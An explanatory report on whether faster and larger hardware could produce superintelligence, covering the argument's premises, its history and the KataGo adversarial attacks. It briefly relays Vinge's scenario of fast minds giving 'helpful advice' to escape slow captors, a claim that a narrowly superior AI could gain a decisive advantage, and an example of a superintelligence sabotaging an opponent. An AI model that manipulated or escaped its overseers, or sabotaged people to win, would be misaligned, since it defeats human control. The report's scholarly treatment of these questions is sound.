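# Human cognitive limits and the case for superintelligence through faster and larger hardware

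## The argument from human limits to superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means a system that performs every cognitive task either far better than all humans or as well as the task allows. A cognitive task is any work that consists of thinking, such as proving a theorem or planning a campaign. The phrase "as well as the task allows" covers tasks like noughts and crosses, which a careful person already plays perfectly. No such system exists in late 2026, and researchers disagree about whether one could exist, and how and when anyone would build it.

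Many arguments that superintelligence is possible begin with human limits. In the simplest version, the first premise is that the human brain is small, slow and hard to copy, and that human reasoning is far from the best possible. The second is that a machine could do what the brain does while being larger, faster and easier to copy. The conclusion is that a machine could exceed people at every cognitive task.

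That version packs several claims together, and a reader can accept some while rejecting others. Taken apart, the argument has five premises:

1. Human cognition is not at the limit of what is possible.
2. Machines can carry out the functions that human cognition carries out.
3. The brain's limits on speed, size and copying do not apply to machines.
4. More speed and more scale improve performance at every cognitive task that leaves room for improvement.
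5. The necessary hardware and software will exist by some date.

### Support and objections

Carlsmith (2021) briefly defends premise 1 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He writes that human abilities to plan, learn and reason are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit". They depend on a single organ that has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. He adds that cognitive ability varies among people and across species, and that machines already approach or exceed human skill at tasks such as calculation and game-playing. Variation among people shows that the average person is below the limit, but the best person may not be. The machine results are better evidence, since a program that beats a world champion proves that the champion had room to improve, but each result covers only one task. Narayanan, a computer scientist, objects in slides for the World Bank that most tasks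 aren't like chess, and that human ability has intrinsic limits and limits of knowledge as well as computational ones. If so, premise 1 could hold by a wide margin for chess but a thin one for, say, forecasting an election.

Philosophers have long disputed premise 2, that machines can do what human cognition does. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defends it through brain emulation, meaning a simulation of the brain's internal processes close enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. He argues that the brain, like any other organ, is a machine in the sense that it consists of law-governed parts interacting in law-governed ways. He expects that people will eventually be able to emulate it, because there seems to be no barrier to simulating physical processes ever more closely. An emulation that behaves as a person does would be a human-level artificial intelligence.

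Critics have attacked every step of the argument. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about what formal systems cannot prove, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that a computing machine could emulate human cognitive activity. John Searle and Ned Block held that even a successful emulation might lack a mind. Chalmers sets aside Searle and Block's objection by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour, which doesn't weaken the argument because superintelligence is a matter of performance, not consciousness. He replies to Dreyfus and Penrose that the machine needn't be an ordinary computer. If the brain exploits some exotic quantum process, as Penrose holds, engineers could build a device that exploits it too. This reply saves premise 2 but somewhat weakens premise 3, because a device full of exotic quantum parts might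 be as hard to copy as a brain, whereas digital programs are easy to copy and speed up.

A more general defence comes from physics. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) sets out the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine (a mathematical idealisation of an ordinary computer) can compute any function that a physical process can compute. The thesis cannot be proved like a theorem, but the argument for it is that quantum mechanics, as far as anyone knows, underlies everything, a quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer. Since the brain is a physical system, an ordinary computer could in principle compute whatever the brain computes. But simulating a quantum computer on an ordinary one can take exponentially more computation, and the thesis does not guarantee that the program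 would finish in a useful time.

Premise 3 rests on familiar facts about software. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, point out in *From AGI to ASI* that an AI system is a program, so any sufficiently powerful computer can run it, and engineers can speed it up, pause it, or copy it together with everything it has learned. They also list faster input and output, a much larger working memory and the pooling of experience among copies. All of these advantages grow with computing power. The researchers record one dissent, by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, on whose view at least one human limit is also a strength. He argues that humans communicate through a very narrow channel, which forces them to form deep models of the world and of one another. A machine without this bottleneck might never need such abstractions and so never acquire them.

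Most of the argument's difficulty lies in premise 4, especially in the word "every". Genewein and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the argument, warn that adding computation to brute-force search fails in chess and virtually all other domains beyond toy problems. Capability gains came from better search methods. They also note that physical processes such as cell growth limit the speed of many experiments, so a faster thinker would still have to wait for results.

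Premise 5 covers both hardware and software, and a forecaster may have good evidence for only one. Chalmers judged in 2010 that software was the bigger bottleneck, and that hardware trends were therefore a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive.

### Three conclusions

Writers draw three different conclusions from this material, sometimes within a single paragraph. The most modest is that superintelligence is possible. This depends only on premises 1 and 2, that there is room above human performance and that machines can do the kind of thing human cognition does. These premises leave a gap, because a machine that can match people might still be unable to surpass them. The physical Church–Turing thesis closes most of that gap, since better-than-human cognition would also be a physical process. The conclusion doesn't depend on the speed of machines, the ability to copy them, or any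 predicted date. Superintelligence could be possible but still a thousand years away if it requires an idea that nobody has had.

A bolder conclusion is that faster and larger hardware is a route to superintelligence. It depends on the first four premises and requires a strong version of premise 4. Speed and scale must improve performance at every task until the machine is far better than all humans or has reached the best the task allows. If returns flatten out early at even a few important tasks, hardware yields a machine that is superhuman at many things (reliably better at them than the best humans) but not superintelligent.

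To conclude that superintelligence will arrive by a given date, a forecaster who expects it to come from hardware needs all five premises. One who expects it to come from better algorithms can do without premises 3 and 4, but still has to say when those algorithms will be found. Chalmers makes any such forecast conditional on the absence of what he calls defeaters: disasters, a lack of interest in building superintelligence, or active prevention.

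Confusing these conclusions causes problems for both critics and defenders of the argument. Failed forecasts are evidence against premise 5, but not against the possibility of superintelligence. If defenders show that physics permits much faster minds, they support premise 3, but they must still show that faster minds would do better at the tasks in question.

### Basic terms for brains and computers

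A neuron is a nerve cell that signals by sending a spike, a brief electrical pulse, along a fibre towards other neurons. A synapse is the junction where one neuron's spike affects the next neuron. According to Carlsmith, the human brain has about 100 billion neurons and between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses, and a neuron fires at most hundreds of times a second.

A computer chip consists of transistors, which are tiny electronic switches, and a clock that paces them. The clock rate is the number of ticks per second, around two billion in a modern chip. This rate is not directly comparable to a neuron's few hundred spikes per second, because a tick and a spike are different units of work, and one spike may do what takes a chip many ticks.

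Most current AI systems are built around a model, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters repeatedly, without a programmer setting any by hand, until the model's outputs improve on a large set of examples. Running a model means using it after training to produce answers. Language models process and generate text in units called tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word.

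Engineers measure the computation used to train and run a model in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a number with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Earlier authors count "operations" or "instructions" per second instead. The quantities vary so widely that writers often compare them in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of a thousand.

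By late 2026, according to Genewein and colleagues, the strongest AI systems had proved that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Today's models are still weak at learning continually from experience, at very long tasks and at robust planning.

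### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The claim about hardware is striking because it does not require a machine that thinks better than a person. Suppose engineers built a system that reasoned exactly as well as a competent scientist, mistakes included. At a thousand times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. A million copies of it would outnumber the researchers in a whole specialised field. The system could then finish work that no human, and perhaps no human institution, could finish in the same time, even though the quality of its reasoning had not improved.

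The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave these possibilities their standard names in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or institution across many general areas. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter. It can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do work that other animals cannot.

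Making one mind faster can speed up tasks that adding more minds barely helps with. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Adding people helps when they can work on parts of a task in parallel, but they then have to spend effort communicating. So a single fast mind should be able to do anything a comparable group can, except possibly where the group benefits from its members' different knowledge and approaches.

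Bostrom distinguishes the direct reach of each form of superintelligence, meaning the tasks it is good at itself, from its indirect reach, which includes what it could do by first building one of the other forms. He holds that the forms differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach. A fast enough team of human-quality engineers could, given enough time, design a mind of higher quality. This is how a hardware route that starts with ordinary human thinking is supposed to lead to superintelligence in the full sense. The step is a weak point in the argument because it takes for granted that human-quality thought, given a great deal of time, can invent something better than itself.

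### How the argument developed

The founding text, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), was written by a statistician. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This gave the argument a way to get from slightly above human level to far above it. Good expected computers to gain perhaps a million-fold advantage over the brain in pulse rate, but he did not think this would be enough. The machine would probably also have to be "ultraparallel", performing a great many operations at once. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century.

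Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, distinguished the speed of a mind from its quality. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He argued that over years of their own time, the prisoners could surely devise "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Vinge called this fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something more than a sped-up human-equivalent mind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would produce any human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's life.

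The example of a sped-up dog mind is a fair objection to treating speed as a substitute for quality, but it weakens the case for the hardware route less than it first appears to. Human thought, unlike a dog's, produced calculus and genetics over centuries, so centuries' worth of human-quality thought run at high speed might plausibly yield discoveries on that scale. Speed cannot supply any insight that humans would never reach however long they had.

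In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, and argued that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. He also noted that animals learn one at a time, whereas each customer's copy of a speech-recognition program arrives fully trained. The economist Robin Hanson questioned the hardware claim in a published exchange, Hanson and Moravec (1998). If progress follows the computer on the median researcher's desk, Hanson asked, couldn't one speed it up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest?

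Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, treated hardware and software as separate requirements. Once human-level AI existed, he argued, it would grow more capable even if nobody improved the software, because each new generation of processors would make it think faster. After a few doublings it would be a "weak superintelligence", with roughly human abilities at much greater speed. Machines' achievements would also accumulate in a way that human achievements do not, because one system could load another's learned skills without repeating the training. His later postscripts provide some evidence against relying on hardware alone. By 2005 the fastest supercomputer had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's processing power, but Bostrom reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

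In *Plenty of Room Above Us* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser argued against the assumption that human ability is a natural stopping place. He wrote that human intelligence is where it is because of accidents such as how slowly neurons fire and how large a skull fits through a primate's birth canal. He listed several ways a machine could go further. One was serial depth, since a computer can rapidly carry out computations that take more than about a hundred steps in sequence, and the brain cannot. Another was rationality, because he thought engineers could build machines from the start to approximate ideal reasoning. The rationality argument has aged badly because developers train today's language models largely on human text, so nobody can assume that the models' reasoning is free of human faults.

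Bostrom's 2014 book gathered these advantages and sorted them into hardware and software. Carlsmith then restated the starting point more carefully. He claims that hard limits also apply to people working in groups and with technology, because groups and technology still depend centrally on the brain. This answers the objection that humanity has already overcome the brain's limits by inventing writing, universities and computers.

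Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *How smart could a superintelligence get?* as an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that, even without any gain in the quality of thought, physics allows minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep and copy themselves. They add that an AI strongly superior to humans on only one or two dimensions might already have a decisive advantage, just as small leads in technology and strategy have let some human groups dominate others. If they are right, the practical worry would remain even if premise 4 failed for many tasks, though an AI superior on so few dimensions would not be a superintelligence as defined here.

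Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar for superintelligence. It must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so perhaps ten times faster. They still think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence. They make this judgement about collectives and organisations of AI systems in particular, and leave open how far such systems could go before diminishing returns or hard limits on computing power stopped them.

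## What "superhuman", "efficient" and "optimal" mean

A chess player is superhuman if it can beat the world champion, efficient if no grandmaster's advice would improve its play, and optimal if it plays perfectly. Writers on superintelligence often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

### A scale of machine ability

Yudkowsky distinguishes these achievements with an eight-level scale in *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry on Arbital, a reference website about mathematics and AI safety. The scale compares a machine with people in one domain at a time, and most of the examples come from computer chess.

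| Level | Meaning | Yudkowsky's example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | The machine can do nothing that its human operators cannot do | Chess in 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | The machine is clearly weaker but has some surprising moves | Chess in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | The machine wins some contests and loses others | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
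| High-human | The machine matches exceptionally able people | Chess just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | The machine always wins | Chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves the machine's results | Chess in about 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | The machine is far beyond people, because the ceiling is very high or because it exploits principles they have not grasped | Speed at arithmetic; the first signs in Go in 2017 |
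| Optimal | Nothing could do better | Checkers from 2007 |

The record of matches fits the chess dates fairly well. In 1996 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a game to IBM's computer Deep Blue but won the match 4–2. He lost the rematch a year later. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then champion, lost two games and drew four against the program Deep Fritz. Because good players often draw at chess, "always wins" is too strict a test, and "superhuman" is better taken to mean reliably better than the best humans. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from human beginner level to superhuman play.

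The date for "efficient" is less well supported. Yudkowsky based it on his claim that human–computer teams had begun to lose to chess programs playing alone, in tournaments where people may use a program's help. He admitted he had no source for this and asked readers to supply one. In one such tournament in 2017, a program came first and the best human–computer team came third, which supports him. But Kasparov said that year that a team with the right human operator could still beat the strongest machines.

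Yudkowsky also advises against the phrase "human-equivalent" because it suggests a machine with a human mix of strengths, which no computer has ever had. Such a machine would be about as good as a person at both conversation and arithmetic.

### Efficient relative to whom?

Arbital's companion entry, *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, defines "efficient" more exactly. An agent is efficient relative to you in some domain if you cannot systematically foresee mistakes in its beliefs or actions.

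An agent with efficient beliefs can still be wrong. Nobody expects even a superintelligence to know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star. But you should not be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high, because it could follow the same reasoning and correct the estimate. Share prices are the nearest everyday comparison, since they often turn out to have been wrong, yet hardly anyone can reliably predict which way they will move over the next month.

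An agent with efficient actions always chooses a plan that serves its goals at least as well as the best plan you can think of. A modern chess program is efficient in this sense relative to most people. When it makes a move that looks foolish to them, they should conclude that they have missed something. The same Arbital entry says that chess programs are not yet efficient relative to top players, since a grandmaster with hours to think might find a better move.

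That seems to contradict the scale, on which chess programs became efficient in about 2016, but the scale uses a looser standard. Suppose a grandmaster disagrees with a program a hundred times and is right twice. If the grandmaster can't tell which two, following the advice makes the program play worse. The program is efficient by the looser standard, because human advice doesn't improve its play on average, but not by the stricter one, because a human spotted two of its mistakes. The looser standard is easier to test, and this report uses it from here on.

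One reader commented on the entry that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting phenomena but necessary for almost none. A system could transform the economy, or become dangerous, while making errors that people could correct. The reply conceded that writers often assume efficiency where something weaker would do, but defended the concept for a narrower use, testing predictions. If someone predicts that a very capable machine will adopt a certain plan, and a human can see a better plan for the same goal, the prediction is probably wrong. Both points seem right, so showing that a machine is inefficient at some task does little to show that it is weak or harmless.

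### Noughts and crosses, and checkers

Yudkowsky notes that a machine can meet a higher standard on this scale without meeting the lower ones. The simplest example is noughts and crosses, which a person can play perfectly after a little practice. Perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so a perfect program is optimal but not superhuman. It is also efficient relative to humans, because no advice could improve it. The game has no headroom, meaning a gap between the best human performance and the best possible one.

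Checkers has some room for better play, though less than one might expect. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, far too many to check one by one, so the team worked from both ends. They first worked backwards from finished games to compute the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, 39 trillion in all. They then searched forwards from the opening until the lines of play needed for the proof reached those positions. Dozens of computers did the work, on and off, over 18 years. The resulting strategy never loses from the starting position against any opponent.

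The greatest human checkers player, Marion Tinsley, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. He narrowly beat Chinook, the program built by Schaeffer's team, in 1992, and withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of illness. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any living player. But even a perfect program could have beaten Tinsley only when he made one of his rare mistakes. In Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence*, Schaeffer said that no living person could ever win a game against the full program, but that someone who played perfectly might draw. Machine play at checkers is therefore optimal but not far better than the best human play.

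The proof also shows that "optimal" needs a stated measure. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that their strategy guarantees at least a draw, but that the proof does not always contain the winning reply to a blunder. A player who relied on the proof alone might draw with a beginner whom any club player would beat. Such a player would be optimal in guaranteed result but not necessarily in score against weak opponents.

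### KataGo: superhuman but not efficient

Go presents the opposite problem, because a program can be far better than any champion and still make mistakes that an amateur would avoid. KataGo, a freely available Go program, learned by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to judge positions and searches through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

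Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker began with random play and faced a series of KataGo copies, starting with early, weak ones. Each copy was frozen, so it could not learn from its losses. The attacker could query KataGo's network for its response to any position but had no access to the network's parameters.

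The attacker first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while play could still change the outcome, and the attacker lost 1,000 games out of 1,000. They trained a new attacker against the patched program. This attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

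At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, but the ring attack beat it in 97% of 1,000 games. More search helped only somewhat. At 10 million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The attacker is bad enough at Go that amateurs beat it. Yet the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals would beat the attacker. The three can't be ranked in a single order from weakest to strongest, but Yudkowsky's scale, like any rating system, depends on such an order.

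People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the researchers' account for general readers, describes the strategy as simple enough to teach.

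KataGo was not efficient relative to humans, because a person watching the game could have warned it that the ring was in danger, and the warning would have saved the game. The flaw stayed hidden for years because such rings rarely arise in games between people. It is true that a machine found the weakness, using a great deal of computation, and that enough practice against a perfect copy of a human champion might also expose weaknesses. But this only affects who deserves credit for the wins.

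Later attempts to repair the flaw did not succeed. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Training on ring positions.** KataGo's developers had started some of its practice games from positions with a ring on the board. A new attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games with a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. Another beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games with a larger ring, even at 65,536 visits.
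- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn. A fresh attacker then beat the final defender in 81% of games at 512 visits, and the last attacker in the series won 42% at 65,536 visits.
- **A different kind of neural network.** KataGo's developer, David Wu, had suggested that its type of network judges groups of stones too locally to handle a big ring. The researchers built a program of about top-human strength on another type, a vision transformer. It lost 78% of its games to a ring attack.

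Training protected a program well against any fixed attack, but not against new variants. People find the variants very similar and about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues conclude that none of the defended programs was as robust as a human player. A human expert could carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

Adam Gleave, who led the research, said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024) that his team had begun to call KataGo "typically superhuman". Wu preferred "superhuman on average", but not "in the worst cases". These qualifications are worth keeping, because KataGo is superhuman by a wide margin against opponents who play ordinary Go but may lose to an amateur who knows about the ring.

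### Efficiency in the use of resources

Engineers and economists use "efficient" in a different sense, to mean getting a result with little energy, time, computation, money or data. A system like this is resource-efficient, but that description is incomplete unless it includes the resource. The two senses vary independently. Deep Blue searched about 200 million chess positions per second in 1997. In 2009 a program on a mobile phone searched fewer than 20,000 per second and played better. The phone program was at least 10,000 times as resource-efficient in positions searched, but that figure alone isn't enough to tell whether a grandmaster's advice would have improved its play.

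A comparison between people and machines needs to cover effort as well as strength. One example involves ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find fairly easy. The solver sees a few examples of a pattern changing according to an unstated rule and has to apply the rule to a new case. In December 2024, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), from ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, reported that a preview of OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on 100 puzzles kept out of public view. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4o, had scored about 5% on the test.

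The preview reached that score by trying each puzzle 1,024 times and generating 5.7 billion tokens in total, or about 56,000 per attempt, roughly the length of a short novel. ARC Prize later put the cost at $4,560 per puzzle, whereas it had paid people about $5. With only six attempts per puzzle, the model scored 75.7% at a cost of $26 each. Raising the score by the last 12 percentage points took about 170 times as many tokens.

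These figures apply to one system at one moment. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, and ARC Prize had expected costs to fall quickly. Because of this episode, ARC Prize now requires a measure of efficiency, such as cost, alongside every score. Without one, a claim that a machine matches people at a task could refer to either a cheap replacement for human work or a laboratory demonstration too expensive to repeat.

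### Three ways to ask whether humans are efficient

Defenders of human ability sometimes say that people are still efficient at certain tasks. Turned round to compare humans with machines, the claim could answer any of three questions:

1. **Performance:** is it true that no machine does the task better than the best humans?
2. **Advice:** is it true that a machine's advice would not improve the best humans' results?
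3. **Resources:** do humans use less of some stated resource for the same result?

A yes to the advice question normally implies a yes to the performance question, because if a machine did the task better, people could improve by copying it, unless its answers came too late or people could not carry them out. The reverse does not hold, because a weaker machine can catch a stronger player's mistakes. In early 1996 Kasparov was still better at chess than any machine, so the answer to the performance question was yes. But Deep Blue had just won a game against him, and a program that strong could presumably have warned him of some tactical blunders, so the answer to the advice question was probably already no. The answer to the resource question was yes if the resource was positions examined, since no person comes close to considering millions of positions a second.

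On ARC-AGI's 400 public puzzles in 2024, the o3 preview scored 91.5% in its expensive setting, while people recruited online averaged about 64%. The model had clearly passed the average participant, but it had not clearly passed the best humans, because ARC Prize described the puzzles it failed as straightforward for people. Its advice would have helped many participants but done little for someone who could already solve every puzzle. The expensive setting cost $1,900 a puzzle, some 380 times as much as people, who cost about $5. The model might still have been faster than people, since its cheaper setting needed only 1.3 minutes each on the 100 hidden puzzles.

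A practised human player of noughts and crosses meets the criteria for performance and advice but not for time, because a program can choose its moves far faster. So two people may agree about every fact and still disagree about whether humans are "efficient" at the game, because they mean different things by the word. Disputes about harder tasks often have the same cause. For example, it is consistent to say that a translator's brain runs on about 20 watts and that a machine makes fewer errors, though people may cite these facts on opposite sides.

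### What "on all tasks" has to mean

Arbital's *Superintelligent* requires a superintelligence to be strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. A system can therefore qualify even if it only ties with humans at noughts and crosses, where people can already play optimally. The premise that humans fall short of what is possible needs a similar limit, because it can only hold for most of the tasks that matter, not for every task.

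The words "at least optimal" could create a loophole: whenever a machine only matched people, a defender could say that the task allowed nothing better. The best possible result has been proved for noughts and crosses and checkers, but nobody knows it for diagnosing an illness or negotiating a treaty. In those cases, matching human experts is no evidence that the machine has reached the best possible performance. Anyone who wants to count such a tie towards superintelligence needs separate evidence of what that performance is.

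The boundaries of a task also matter. Arbital points out that a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real game of noughts and crosses might sabotage its opponent, an option that doesn't exist in the game on paper. The measure of performance matters too. A careful person with a pencil can add two long numbers as accurately as any machine, but a computer can do it billions of times faster. A claim about all tasks therefore has to specify, for each task, which actions are allowed and whether speed counts.

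KataGo raises a further difficulty. A system could be far better than people on average at every task and still have a weakness like the ring in each one. That system would fail a strict reading of "every task", because playing against someone who has studied your weaknesses is also a cognitive task, and KataGo was worse at it than an amateur who had been warned about the ring.

A commenter on Arbital argues that no superintelligence could have such holes. Predicting the errors in one's own judgements is a task, so a superintelligence would be better at it than any human. It would also correct any error it knew about, so no human could foresee an error that it had failed to remove. This argument works only if "better than any human" means better in every case. If it means better on average, a machine could find a thousand of its own mistakes for every one that people noticed, and people could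 still notice one it had missed.

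## How far human reasoning falls short of the best possible

Premise 1 of the argument, that human cognition is not at the limit of what is possible, requires a standard of good reasoning that does not depend on people. Probability theory provides one for reasoning from evidence. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence, based on how probable the hypothesis was beforehand and how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false.

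### Bayes' rule and the base-rate error

Suppose that 1% of the women who attend a routine screening have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers, but it also gives a positive result for 9.6% of women without cancer. For a woman who tests positive, Bayes' rule gives:

P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

The numerator is the share of all women who have cancer and test positive, and the denominator is the share who test positive for any reason. A woman who tests positive has only a 7.8% chance of having cancer, because there are so many more healthy women that their false positives far outnumber the true positives.

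*How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) recounts a 1982 report by David Eddy in which 95 out of 100 physicians put the figure between 70% and 80%, nearly ten times too high. They had apparently mistaken the test's detection rate for the answer and ignored the base rate, the 1% they started from.

In 1972 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky concluded that man "is not Bayesian at all". Their work made base-rate neglect one of the best-known cognitive biases, or systematic errors of judgement. Others include anchoring, in which a number people have just heard pulls their estimates towards it, and the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone.

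Gigerenzer and Hoffrage blamed these errors on the use of percentages. For most of history people learned about risks by meeting cases one at a time, and percentages became common only in the nineteenth century. The screening problem is much easier in counts of people. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again 7.8%. People solving the problem this way don't have to account for the base rate separately because the counts already include it.

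To test this, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems of this type to 60 students who had never encountered Bayes' rule. They accepted an answer as Bayesian only if both the number and the student's written working fitted the rule. 16% of answers met this standard when the problems used percentages, compared with 46% when they used counts. In a shorter version of the problems, which required less calculation, the figures were 28% and 50%.

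Later studies also found that counts help, but the size of the benefit varied widely. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a study of 160 gynaecologists, of whom 21% solved the screening problem from probabilities. After learning to translate probabilities into counts, 87% solved it. Without training, however, most people fail even with counts. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* summarises a meta-analysis of 35 studies in which average success rates were about 24% with counts and 4% with probabilities.

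This reply works well against the claim that people are incapable of Bayesian reasoning. It is less convincing when human reasoning is compared with an ideal standard, because the two wordings contain the same information and an ideal reasoner would answer both correctly.

Yet the doctors' error is also weak evidence for premise 1, because anyone who knows the rule and has a pencil will get the correct answer of 7.8%. No machine can improve on that, just as no machine can play noughts and crosses better than a trained person.

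Harder problems do leave room to improve on human reasoning. A doctor weighing 30 symptoms and conditions, each either present or absent, faces more than a billion combinations, too many to work through by hand. A computer can work through them, but with 300 such factors there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe. Unless the problem has some structure that allows shortcuts, the computer has to approximate too. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* similarly argues that exact Bayesian inference would require too much energy and time for brains. On large problems, no physical reasoner can follow Bayes' rule exactly, so people and machines can differ only in how closely they approximate it.

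### Working memory and ten bits per second

Working memory holds the information a person is keeping in mind and using at one moment, and its capacity is easier to measure than the quality of reasoning. The psychologist Nelson Cowan argued in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) that it holds only about four "chunks" when people cannot rehearse or regroup the material. A chunk is anything the person already knows as a unit, so a dozen letters may be twelve chunks, or only four if they form four familiar abbreviations. People can work around much of this limit through expertise and writing, but these help least when a problem requires considering many unfamiliar things at once.

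A second limit is speed. Zheng and Meister estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, whereas the senses take in about a billion. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so ten bits can identify one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities. Markus Meister gave The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, the example of a typist, who could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

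Zheng and Meister's main example is a typist. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Each character of English carries only about one bit, because the text before it makes most letters easy to guess, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. The calculation leaves out how hard the typist strikes each key, since that doesn't affect the text.

Slow fingers could explain the low rates, so the paper also covers feats in which people take in information before they have to move. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, at 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who studied binary digits for five minutes and recalled 1,467 of them took in 4.9 bits per second.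 Another memorised the order of a pack of cards at 17.7 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister estimate that each cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second. This is roughly 100 million times the information rate of human behaviour, a gap they consider largely unexplained.

The figure of 10 bits per second is approximate. The paper's table ranges from about 5 bits per second for simple choices in a laboratory to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. It lists speech at 39, three times the figure for listening, partly because the speech figure makes less allowance for what a listener could predict from context. Even if the figure of 10 were ten times too low, the ratio of 100 million would only fall to 10 million.

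A better objection is that the two numbers in the ratio measure different things. The billion bits per second is the capacity of cells in the eye, much of which is taken up by near-duplicate signals from neighbouring points in the scene, while the 10 bits per second counts only choices that matter to a task. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second, so the eye has compressed the signal more than tenfold before it reaches the brain.

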